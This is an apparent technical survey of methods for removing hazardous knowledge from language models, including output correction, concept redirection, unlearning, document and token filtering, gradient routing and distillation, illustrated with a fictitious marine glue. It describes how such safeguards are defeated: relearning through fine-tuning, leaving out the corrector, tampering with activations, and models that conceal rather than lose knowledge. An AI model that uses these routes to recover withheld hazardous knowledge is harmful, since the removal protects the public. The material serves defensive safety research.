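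| CURE | 2.3% | 4.8% |

The original model leaked a fact in only 15.6% of its answers to indirect questions, which describe an author without giving the name, probably because a vague description fits many authors. RMU stopped nearly all the leaks from direct questions but lowered the indirect leak rate by only one percentage point. Models trained with gradient ascent, DPO or NPO leaked little on either kind of question, but their scores on the authors they should have remembered roughly halved, from 0.995 to about 0.5. Telling the model to act ignorant produced more indirect leaks than leaving it alone.

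The measure can count a good guess as a leak, which explains the reference model's 24%. That model was trained on text about similar authors, but not about these. When asked how the city of Baku had inspired an author, for example, it mentioned the city's rich history and culture, and this counted as a leak.

CURE, the system that Kim and colleagues propose, leaves the original model alone and inspects its answers:

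1. The original model writes a draft answer.
2. A keyword search compares the question and the draft with a stored list of facts to withhold, and fetches the closest entries.
3. A corrector, which is a small set of extra weights attached to the model for this step, reads the draft alongside those entries and estimates whether the draft reveals any of them.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, the corrector rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user receives the draft unchanged.

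CURE handles indirect questions better because it checks the draft answer. A question about a boat may not mention Tarnol or salt water, but an answer that reveals the secret has to state it in some form. The developer can also add a fact to the list without further training. On average, answering with CURE took about a third longer than answering without it.

CURE leaves every fact in the original weights, and those facts may appear in the draft, so the model is neither ignorant nor unaware. A relearning test would be pointless because anyone who holds the weights can leave out the corrector. The system also needs a written list of facts to withhold. This is a minor problem when the facts concern a fictitious author's family, but a list of hazardous knowledge would itself need guarding.

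CURE's score on WMDP is evidence that the system still has the hazardous knowledge and conceals it. With the model Zephyr-7B, CURE cut accuracy on the biology questions from 62% to 0.08%, while 97% of its answers were still one of the options given. A system can score so far below chance only if some part of it identifies the right answer and avoids it.

### Making one concept pass for another

Most questions about Tarnol, however they are worded, make the model represent the same glue internally. Some methods therefore act on that representation instead of on particular answers. Rank-one concept redirection (ROCR), which Ye and colleagues introduced along with ORT, makes the model process one concept as if it were another. In their main example, the model processes the novelist Stephen King as if he were Donald Trump.

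ROCR relies on earlier research into how models recall facts. As a model reads a name, its early layers gather information about the name at its last token, and later steps use this to retrieve what the model knows about the person. ROCR changes one weight matrix, W, in one of the early layers:

1. Run five sentences containing the unwanted name through the model. Record the activations that enter W at the last token of the name, and average them. Call the result k.
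2. Average the layer's final activations for the unwanted name, and do the same for the replacement. Call the difference between them R. Adding R to the layer's output moves it from the old concept to the new one.
3. Change W so that k produces the old output plus R, while ordinary text produces the same output as before.

To protect ordinary text, Ye and colleagues record activations from 100,000 Wikipedia entries and build a filter, P, that removes every direction these activations use. Their formula for the new weights simplifies to

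W′ = W + R(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + s)

where s is the squared length of Pk, the part of k that passes the filter. If an activation lies entirely in the protected directions, the added term is zero and nothing changes. For the unwanted name, the output moves s/(1 + s) of the way to the replacement, so s = 9 gives nine tenths of the full shift. If the name had no activity outside the protected directions, s would be zero and the edit would do nothing. ROCR thus works best on a concept that leaves a distinctive mark in the network.

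The edit takes about 21 seconds, not counting the one-off work on Wikipedia, while gradient ascent takes nearly eight minutes and DPO takes forty minutes. It also does little harm. Across ORT's four forms, the probability of the right answer for people in the retain set never fell by more than 8%. The edited model's answers are fluent. For example, it completed "Stephen King is often referred to as the 'King of" with "real estate", and gave *The Art of the Deal* as King's first novel.

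Such a model holds a false belief, which Kubyshkina and Petrolo would call disbelieving ignorance, so it is neither ignorant in the full sense nor unaware. Ye and colleagues found that the best replacement is a popular concept of the same kind. For Tarnol, that might be epoxy, a glue that boat builders use because it withstands sea water. The redirected model would then confidently recommend Tarnol for a hull. They also tried redirecting the name to random noise, which worked slightly less well, and to a pattern that makes the model refuse. The refusal version did best on plain questions, but its results varied more across different forms of question. It would be the safer choice for Tarnol, since a boat builder who got a refusal would at least know to look elsewhere.

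The original knowledge probably survives the edit, because ROCR changes how the model processes a name but not the later layers that supply facts about what it names. The edited Llama model still gave the right multiple-choice letter a probability of 54%, so the redirection was incomplete even when the question used the name. The edit might not take effect at all if a question describes Tarnol without naming it, or if the question is reversed so that the name is the answer. ORT tests neither case. Ye and colleagues also assume that the questioner has no access to the weights, which rules out relearning. Since the edit changes only one matrix, further training might have very little to undo.

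### Using the model's own judgement

Redirection requires a name, but many hazardous subjects have no single name, and a developer can't list every sentence that belongs to them. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which uses the model itself to identify what belongs to the concept.

A model that only predicts text can make such judgements through Bayes' rule. If a passage becomes much more likely when the text before it announces an expert on marine glues, the passage is probably about marine glues. In outline, ELM uses this ability as follows:

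1. The original model acts as a classifier and judges how strongly a possible continuation belongs to the unwanted concept.
2. These judgements define a new set of probabilities, in which continuations that belong to the concept are less likely.
3. Training adjusts the model to match the new probabilities. It makes only low-rank updates, which change a large weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller ones.

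In a simplified example, a model completes "Tarnol joints fail in" with "salt water" 60% of the time, "frost" 20% and "strong sunlight" 20%. By the model's own estimates, "salt water" is nine times as typical of the unwanted subject as of other text, while the other two are equally typical of both. ELM therefore divides 60 by 9, which gives about 7, and leaves the others at 20. After rescaling to a total of 100%, "salt water" has 14% and the others 43% each. Unlike gradient ascent, ELM specifies where the removed probability should go, which helps to keep the text coherent.

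In the example, the new model confidently gives frost or sunlight as the cause, so readable text doesn't show that it recognises its own ignorance. A model can also remove only the facts it identifies as part of the concept, so it will miss facts about the theatrical resin if it has never connected that resin with marine glues.

Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on biosecurity, cybersecurity and a literary subject. The edited models scored close to chance on questions about the erased subject, kept their performance on unrelated tests and resisted adversarial attacks. This is better evidence that the knowledge is gone than ROCR provides, because the questions and attacks can probe the subject in many different ways. But ELM still trains the model to match a set of output probabilities, so, as with RMU, only a relearning test could show whether the knowledge is gone or merely blocked.

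### The harmless uses of a concept

If a method removes a concept so that a model can't answer questions about it however they are worded, people with good reasons to ask also lose access to it. For example, a developer who removed the knowledge that salt water damages glue might prevent a harbour master from learning why a jetty is falling apart.

The harm done by removing knowledge depends partly on how common that knowledge is. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) compared four unlearning methods in two models. The larger model had more trouble forgetting popular subjects, and trying to remove them often damaged related knowledge. Rare facts were much easier to remove without side effects. An obscure glue is therefore an easy case, and TOFU's invented authors may be too. *DUSK* (2026) tests unlearning on documents that mix facts found only in the forget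 set with facts that also appear in other documents. Nine recent methods often removed the surface text, but they either erased shared facts as well or failed to forget the unique ones.

*ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) examines how the same concept can be used harmfully or harmlessly. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, disinformation and encryption. One text in each pair is a harmful response, and the other applies the same concept constructively. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves, then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. Another language model rated the answers to new questions for harmfulness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The separation score is the helpfulness rating minus the harmfulness rating, and it is high only if the model is helpful in one context and harmless in the other.

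| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

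UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the probabilities of the unwanted tokens. Gradient ascent made the model harmless mostly because the model could no longer do useful work. RMU did best of the four unlearning methods but reached only half the separation of a model that had never seen the harmful texts. It did better in a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scoring 0.53.

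Which concepts were well separated depended more on the model than on the method. "Automation" was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods in a small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four in Llama. A developer therefore can't test a method on one model and assume that it will spare the same harmless uses in another.

Plain refusal training beat all four unlearning methods on this measure. But Kale and Harris acknowledge that ConceptGuard rates only what a model writes, so it can't show whether the knowledge is gone. They also note that one language model wrote the harmful texts and a newer one wrote the harmless texts, so a method might separate the two by style. The benchmark leaves out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, where a developer would most want to know how much harmless biology a model can keep after unlearning.

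### Separating the two uses geometrically

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the harmless uses by confining the unlearning to parts of the network's activity that they hardly touch. At each layer, a token's activations can vary in thousands of directions, but harmless questions about a subject mostly vary along a small share of them. ROCR protects Wikipedia text on the same principle. Ronchetti instead protects harmless questions that lie close to the hazardous subject:

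1. Run 2,076 harmless ConceptGuard questions through the model and record the activations entering the output step of each attention layer in the last quarter of the network.
2. Find the smallest set of directions that accounts for 95% of this activity, measured by squared size. Store them as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Build the filter P = I − VVᵀ, which removes from any activation h the part that lies along these directions.
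4. Train a small add-on, D, by a capped form of gradient ascent on 800 passages of hazardous cybersecurity text, but feed it only the filtered activations.

The layer's output changes from Wh to

Wh + DPh

If h lies entirely within the protected directions, Ph is zero and the output stays the same. The protected directions make up only about 8% of the total, which leaves plenty of room for unlearning. However, this guarantee does not cover the remaining 5% of the activity, or harmless questions that differ from the 2,076 used to build the filter.

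Ronchetti tested the method on four models with about three or four billion weights each. The separation score here is the model's compliance rate on harmless requests minus its compliance rate on hazardous ones. Each cell gives the score before and after unlearning.

| Model | Separation | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.77 → 0.96 | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.69 → 0.77 | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
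| SmolLM3 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite 4.2 | 0.22 → 0.33 | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

After unlearning, Qwen3.5 complied with 3.9% of the hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, and it still complied with every harmless one. But it answered almost as many WMDP questions correctly as before, and Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3 supports this reading, since it almost never refused hazardous requests before the unlearning and was just as compliant afterwards. Only Granite lost much of the hazardous knowledge, and it also lost twenty points on the general exam.

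The perfect record on harmless requests should also be interpreted with care, because the test measures only whether the model complied, not how good its answers were. Granite complied with nearly all of them even after its general ability had collapsed.

A second version of the method needs no training. It calculates the main directions of the hazardous activity and subtracts their effect from the weights, again outside the protected directions. With Qwen3.5 it raised the separation score by less than a hundredth.

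Ronchetti also ran a relearning test on Qwen3.5, with 100 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous passages that the unlearning had not used. Neither version of the method showed any recovery on WMDP, while a model that had unlearned without the filter recovered half of its lost score within 30 steps. For the first version, this is little evidence of durable removal, because unlearning had lowered the score only from 49.4% to 48.2% in this run. That drop is about the size of the standard error of a single score on 1,987 questions, so the model had lost hardly any knowledge that fine-tuning could restore.

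## Keeping knowledge out of the weights during training

If a model never learns that salt water ruins Tarnol, further training has nothing to revive. A developer can get such a model by discarding the texts that contain the fact, hiding only the words that reveal it, or making the network store it in weights that the developer later deletes. The developer can also make a trained model unlearn the fact, then train a new model to imitate that model. All of these methods use far more compute than adjusting a finished model, because they take up most or all of a pretraining run.

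### Filtering whole documents

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read about 15,000 papers from the WMDP biology forget set and pick out scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. The same model then checked whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in the biology papers were in hazardous ones.

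The list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a mixed test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The second stage is therefore a classifier, a small language model that determines which of the flagged documents to discard. It should keep a leaflet about covering coughs, for example, even if the leaflet mentions pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they used another model to rewrite the hazardous ones as lectures, exams and articles, to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of text.

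Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included scientific papers and exam-style questions. The strong filter uses only the keyword list and discards 8.4% of the documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter is the same in the first phase but adds the classifier in the second, where it discards 5.0%. Running both filtering stages on all the text would add only 0.83% to the computation for training one model. All the pretraining for the project ran under a contract worth $476,000.

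The models share the same design and have 6.9 billion weights each. The filtered models trained on some texts twice so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly, so their models are weaker than most others of that size. They also did not fine-tune the models into chatbots.

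### What the filtered models could answer

The stricter set of 868 WMDP biology questions gives a fairer comparison than the full set of 1,273. It leaves out the 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. Those models scored between 50% and 55% on the full set without seeing the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also used a test that shows the model only the question, without the answer options. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. Because the model can't compare the options, it can't use tricks such as picking the longest answer. This test has 1,076 questions, because the other 197 make sense only with the options shown.

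| Filter | WMDP biology, all | Questions with shortcuts | Stricter set | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing when the options were hidden, but both filtered models still scored about nine points above chance on the stricter multiple-choice set. They may have used shortcuts that the three other models missed, or worked out some answers from ordinary biology. Scores fell most on the questions with shortcuts, so using the shortcuts probably also required some of the filtered knowledge.

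Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weakly filtered model scored slightly higher than the unfiltered one on average across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

Filtering might also have lowered the WMDP scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents without hazardous biology. On the stricter set, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between the models barely changed, so lack of practice does not explain it.

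O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit-breaking to an unfiltered model for comparison. It did about as well as filtering on these tests, so a developer worried only about prompts would have little reason to filter. Circuit-breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. It held up better when the prompt included 16 worked examples, but worse against prompts that an algorithm had optimised to draw out correct answers.

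### Tampering with the weights

Filtering is clearly better than safeguards added after training against someone who can change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training each model on the WMDP biology forget set, going through it twice in 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted best, and they estimate the advantage over safeguards added after training at more than a factor of ten.

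Filtering was a weaker defence than a strengthened form of circuit-breaking against one kind of tampering, in which O'Brien and colleagues directly altered the models' internal activity. The filtered models then did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but the alteration didn't work when the answer options were hidden. The researchers suspect that it had improved the models' multiple-choice technique without giving them any knowledge of biology.

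O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to get than the extra steps. The WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. If they are right, filtering protects best when the removed knowledge is hard to find elsewhere, and a determined group with its own experts could still train it back in.

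The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false beliefs. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and added the results to the second phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The errors couldn't have taught the models the correct facts, but reading so much biology may have helped them exploit the remaining shortcuts in the test questions.

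### Filtering single words

Discarding a whole document because of one hazardous sentence also removes harmless text, but a filter that keeps documents that are mostly harmless lets such sentences through. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

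Rathi and Radford first labelled examples of medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features that another model can describe in words, such as "references to health and medical information". They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity. In "insert the catheter", this should mark the whole phrase and not just the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over all the training text.

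They compared two ways of hiding the marked tokens. Masking leaves them in the text, but the model does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each one with a placeholder. Suppose a text reads "Tarnol joints fail in salt water, so never use it on a hull". Under masking, the model does not learn to predict "salt water" there, but the words are still in its input, and it may learn that they make "hull" more likely later in the sentence. Removal prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

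Removing tokens from the training data worked best. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text so badly that an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Matching a model trained on filtered documents took about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Removing tokens lowered biology scores slightly and did not affect scores in other subjects.

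Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers and measured how much text each needed to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as one unlearned with RMU. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found for document filtering over circuit-breaking. The subject may explain part of the difference, since medicine appears in all sorts of web pages, while the biology in the WMDP papers is specialised and easier to keep out by discarding documents.

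### Giving hazardous text its own weights

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants to offer virology to vaccine researchers and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. Gradient routing is meant to provide both from one training run. The gradient specifies how to change each weight after a training example, and *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed controlling which weights each example can change. If hazardous texts change only certain weights, the developer can later delete those weights and the knowledge with them.

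Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject and sort the training texts into three groups:

- Hazardous texts pass through the whole network but change only the reserved weights.
- Texts known to be harmless pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
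- Texts with an uncertain label train the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM by training a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. For any given level of general ability, SGTM removed more biology than filtering did, but it slowed learning of everything else by about 6%. It took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to bring the model up to the level of one trained normally. A model trained on strictly filtered data, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed only 13 million.

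*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. For each subject, its method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra units, called a module, to every layer of the network. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each module was a tenth of the size of the layer component it extended. The model had 800 million weights and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each subject.

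| Text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | general weights, plus one random module a fifth of the time | all the weights in use |
| Virology | general weights and the virology module | the module always, the general weights half of the time |
| Unlabelled | general weights and all modules | all the weights in use |

The output of the extended component is a sum:

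h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m₅E₅(h_in)

E₁ is the general part, E₂ to E₅ are the four modules, and each m is 1 or 0. Deleting the virology module means setting its m to 0. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, which would take 16 runs with filtering. During training on labelled text, at most one module was active at a time, but the finished model worked just as well on virology with all four active.

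Roland and colleagues freeze the general weights for only half of the virology text, so these weights still learn something from the rest. Freezing them for more of the text would isolate virology knowledge better, but it would make the model worse at virology even with the module in place.

Roland and colleagues measure success by how well a model predicts text on a subject. They find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted that text equally well, and express it as a fraction of the full training run. A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. Models improve fastest early on, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean 40% of the knowledge is missing.

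The first test of GRAM used children's stories sorted by topic. With the module for alien encounters switched on, the model scored 0.99 on stories about that topic, the same as a model trained normally on data that included those stories but left out the other special topics. With the module for deadlines switched off, the GRAM model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines, and the model trained on filtered data scored 0.65. The GRAM model's general ability was slightly lower, at 0.94 compared with 0.96.

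In the 800-million-weight model, GRAM's results matched those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Fine-tuning on a removed subject restored little knowledge of it with either method, but largely restored it in a model that had undergone unlearning with the maximum entropy method. This was a mild test because it used about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many.

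A simpler method did equally well. Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and trained a small removable add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. Unlike GRAM's modules, the adapters interfered with one another when several were on. But a developer who needs only one subject at a time may not need gradient routing.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

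Developers often train a new model, the student, to reproduce the output of an existing one, the teacher. This is called distillation, and its usual purpose is to make a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distillation can also remove knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed. The student starts with random weights and learns only from the teacher's output, so it can't learn a fact that remains in the teacher's weights but leaves no trace in that output.

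Their first experiment used one model trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output almost matched the English-only model's on both English and Korean text. When they then fine-tuned it on Korean, it quickly recovered the language. A student model that started from random weights and was trained to copy the same English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

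This exposes a flaw in Brimhall and colleagues' weaker standard for unlearning. The standard concerns only a model's outputs, so the bilingual model comes close to meeting it even though it retains its knowledge of Korean.

Developers have no perfect model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning: maximum entropy, RMU, or gradient ascent with a retain set. In every case the student relearned the forbidden skill more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher had kept more of the forbidden skill and lost more of the permitted one, because a student can learn any forbidden skill that remains in its teacher's outputs.

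Training a student from scratch costs about as much as pretraining. To save some of that, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of starting again:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

UNDO then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. The parameter α controls the damage, from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which erases them. Values in between remove some of the suppressed knowledge, leaving less to relearn. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training text.

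Needing fewer labels saves little, since O'Brien and colleagues labelled their whole training set for under 1% of the cost of training. UNDO best suits a developer who already plans to distil a model, because applying unlearning first adds little work. It also improved resistance on WMDP, but the detailed comparisons used a language model with 100 million weights and tested the removal of a whole language or a type of arithmetic. It's less clear that single facts would be removed as cleanly.

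### Whether the topic survives

A model trained on filtered data may have learned that a topic exists but not its details, or it may not have learned of the topic at all. None of these studies can distinguish the two cases, because none tests the model on a task where the removed topic is relevant but not mentioned.

Rathi and Radford come closest, with a linear probe trained to separate medical tokens from others. The probe worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seem to represent medicine as one unfamiliar area without distinguishing the fields within it. This shows that a model can recognise the topic when someone else raises it, but not that the model would ever raise it unprompted.

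After training as chatbots, the filtered models usually answered medical questions with nonsense or confident falsehoods instead of responding that they didn't know. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused both kinds at similar rates.

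They suggest that the model with removed tokens was distinguishing words it had trained on from words it hadn't. If so, it can roughly detect where its knowledge ends, which brings it closer to introspective forgetting than a model that refuses questions it could answer. But this ability is too coarse for a model to decline a question about Tarnol and salt water while answering one about Tarnol's price.

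Whether filtering leaves a model ignorant or unaware probably depends on how much text the filter discards. Suppose a developer removes every text that mentions both the glue Tarnol and salt water. The training data still includes price lists that mention Tarnol and texts about other glues that fail at sea, so the model can form the question of whether Tarnol would hold on a hull but is ignorant of the answer. If the developer discards everything about glues and water, the model may never form the question, which is closer to unawareness. O'Brien and colleagues' filter keeps documents with fewer than two of its keywords, so their models have presumably learned from many passing references to dangerous germs that the subject exists.

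The other methods probably leave the topic in place too. A model that sees a placeholder in "Tarnol joints fail in ..." can still learn that something ruins Tarnol. GRAM's general weights learn from some of the virology text, and those weights remain when the module is removed. A distilled student may train on texts about the forbidden subject while copying a teacher that cannot predict what comes next, so it may learn the subject's questions without their answers. These are guesses based on how the methods work. Giving each model the boat builder's request, without mentioning salt water, would test them.

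### Texts with the wrong label

All of these methods except distillation rely on labels for much of the training text, and some labels will be wrong. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, while further errors did less additional harm. A developer can compensate by discarding more of the doubtful text, which removes nearly all the hazardous material and some harmless text. Sufficiently large models could learn most of the harmless knowledge from what remained, though the strictest filters still reduced general ability somewhat.

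Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better than data filtering does. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove Spanish, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. When they filtered out only the labelled ones, the model still learned a good deal of Spanish from a few missed stories. With SGTM, a form of gradient routing, the missed stories did less damage because they mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish. Once these weights begin to specialise, they respond most strongly to any Spanish text, so they absorb most of what the model learns from it.

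GRAM has the same advantage when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues withheld the labels from half of the training text. Filtering treated all unlabelled text as general, and the filtered model scored 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, as did the model with LoRA adapters. GRAM scored 0.60. With complete labels, filtering is at least as good as GRAM, so the case for gradient routing is strongest where a developer cannot label the data well.

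Real labeling errors aren't random, which makes them harder to handle. A classifier that has learned from scientific papers will tend to miss the same knowledge in slang, in another language or in a forum post about a failed glue joint. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question in their blog post on GRAM. The Wikipedia experiment with SGTM is somewhat reassuring, because its labels came from an actual classifier and SGTM still did better than filtering.

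### Entangled knowledge and larger models

Better labels don't help if the same knowledge is both hazardous and useful. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a desirable one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Their subjects were comparatively easy to separate because each had its own body of papers or code. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because these come from a small share of documents. They contrast this with earlier studies in which filtering out toxic language sometimes made a model easier to manipulate. Their own filter discards up to a tenth of the documents, and they warn that this may change a model in ways that standard exams don't detect.

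These methods seem to become more effective in larger models. As models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford's filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones in medicine. Roland and colleagues found the same for virology with filtering and GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although they trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Both results are relative, and Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

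The evidence on whether relearning gets harder as models grow is mixed. GRAM's larger models recovered less of the removed knowledge after fine-tuning, but Roland and colleagues used the same half a million tokens at every size, so larger models got less fine-tuning relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up completely. That amount fell as a share of pretraining computation as the models grew, so an attacker's work did not grow in proportion to the developer's. The share fell faster for RMU, so filtering remained more resistant than RMU.

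All these models, including those of O'Brien and colleagues, are small by commercial standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Developers of leading models have said that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements in 2025 and found no precise details of what the developers had removed or how well the filtering had worked. Anthropic says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and may never do so. Nobody has yet shown that GRAM's separation remains after the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot.

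## Answers worked out from the facts that remain

A model that no longer knows that Tarnol fails in salt water can still deduce this if it knows that Tarnol contains calcin, the resin also found in the theatrical glue, and that calcin dissolves in salt water. To prevent this, the developer must also remove at least one of these two facts.

### Deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a stricter aim called deep unlearning. They write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (calcin, dissolves in, salt water), and add a list of rules that derive new facts from old ones. The closure of a set of facts is everything the rules can produce from it, including the facts themselves. If a model knows the facts K and a method removes the set U, the method has deeply unlearned a target fact t when

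t is not in Closure(K without U)

A removal set is minimal if restoring any fact in it would make the target derivable again. Suppose a model knows six facts:

1. Tarnol fails in salt water.
2. Tarnol contains calcin.
3. Calcin dissolves in salt water.
4. Tarnol is a relabelled version of another glue, Seagrip.
5. Seagrip fails in salt water.
6. Seagrip contains calcin.

The two rules are that a glue fails in any liquid that dissolves one of its ingredients, and that a relabelled glue fails wherever the original does. Under these rules, fact 1 follows from facts 2 and 3, or from facts 4 and 5. It also follows from facts 3, 4 and 6, because facts 3 and 6 together give fact 5. The developer has to remove fact 1 and at least one fact from each of these combinations, and there are four minimal sets of facts whose removal does this.

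| Removed along with fact 1 | What other users lose |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Tarnol's ingredients and origin |
| 3 and 4 | how to dissolve calcin, and Tarnol's origin |
| 3 and 5 | how to dissolve calcin, and the warning about Seagrip |
| 2, 5 and 6 | the ingredients of both glues, and the warning about Seagrip |

Removing only facts 1, 2 and 5 would fail, because the model could infer fact 5 from facts 3 and 6. Three of the minimal sets are equally small, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the others. An actor who needs to take off a false beard would want the developer to keep fact 3, while someone allergic to calcin would want it to keep fact 2.

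Deep unlearning blocks the deduction by removing fact 2 or fact 3. Logical forgetting keeps both facts and instead drops the rule that together they imply fact 1. Unlearning that targets a single answer leaves both facts and the rule in place, so the deduction still works.

A developer can't easily copy the logician's solution, because a language model has no separate rule linking calcin to Tarnol's failure. It applies general knowledge about solvents to every glue, and removing that knowledge would do far more damage than removing one of the two facts.

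### The cost of removing one fact

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning on an invented family of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, the largest being Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, using gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods. Deeply unlearning a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts.

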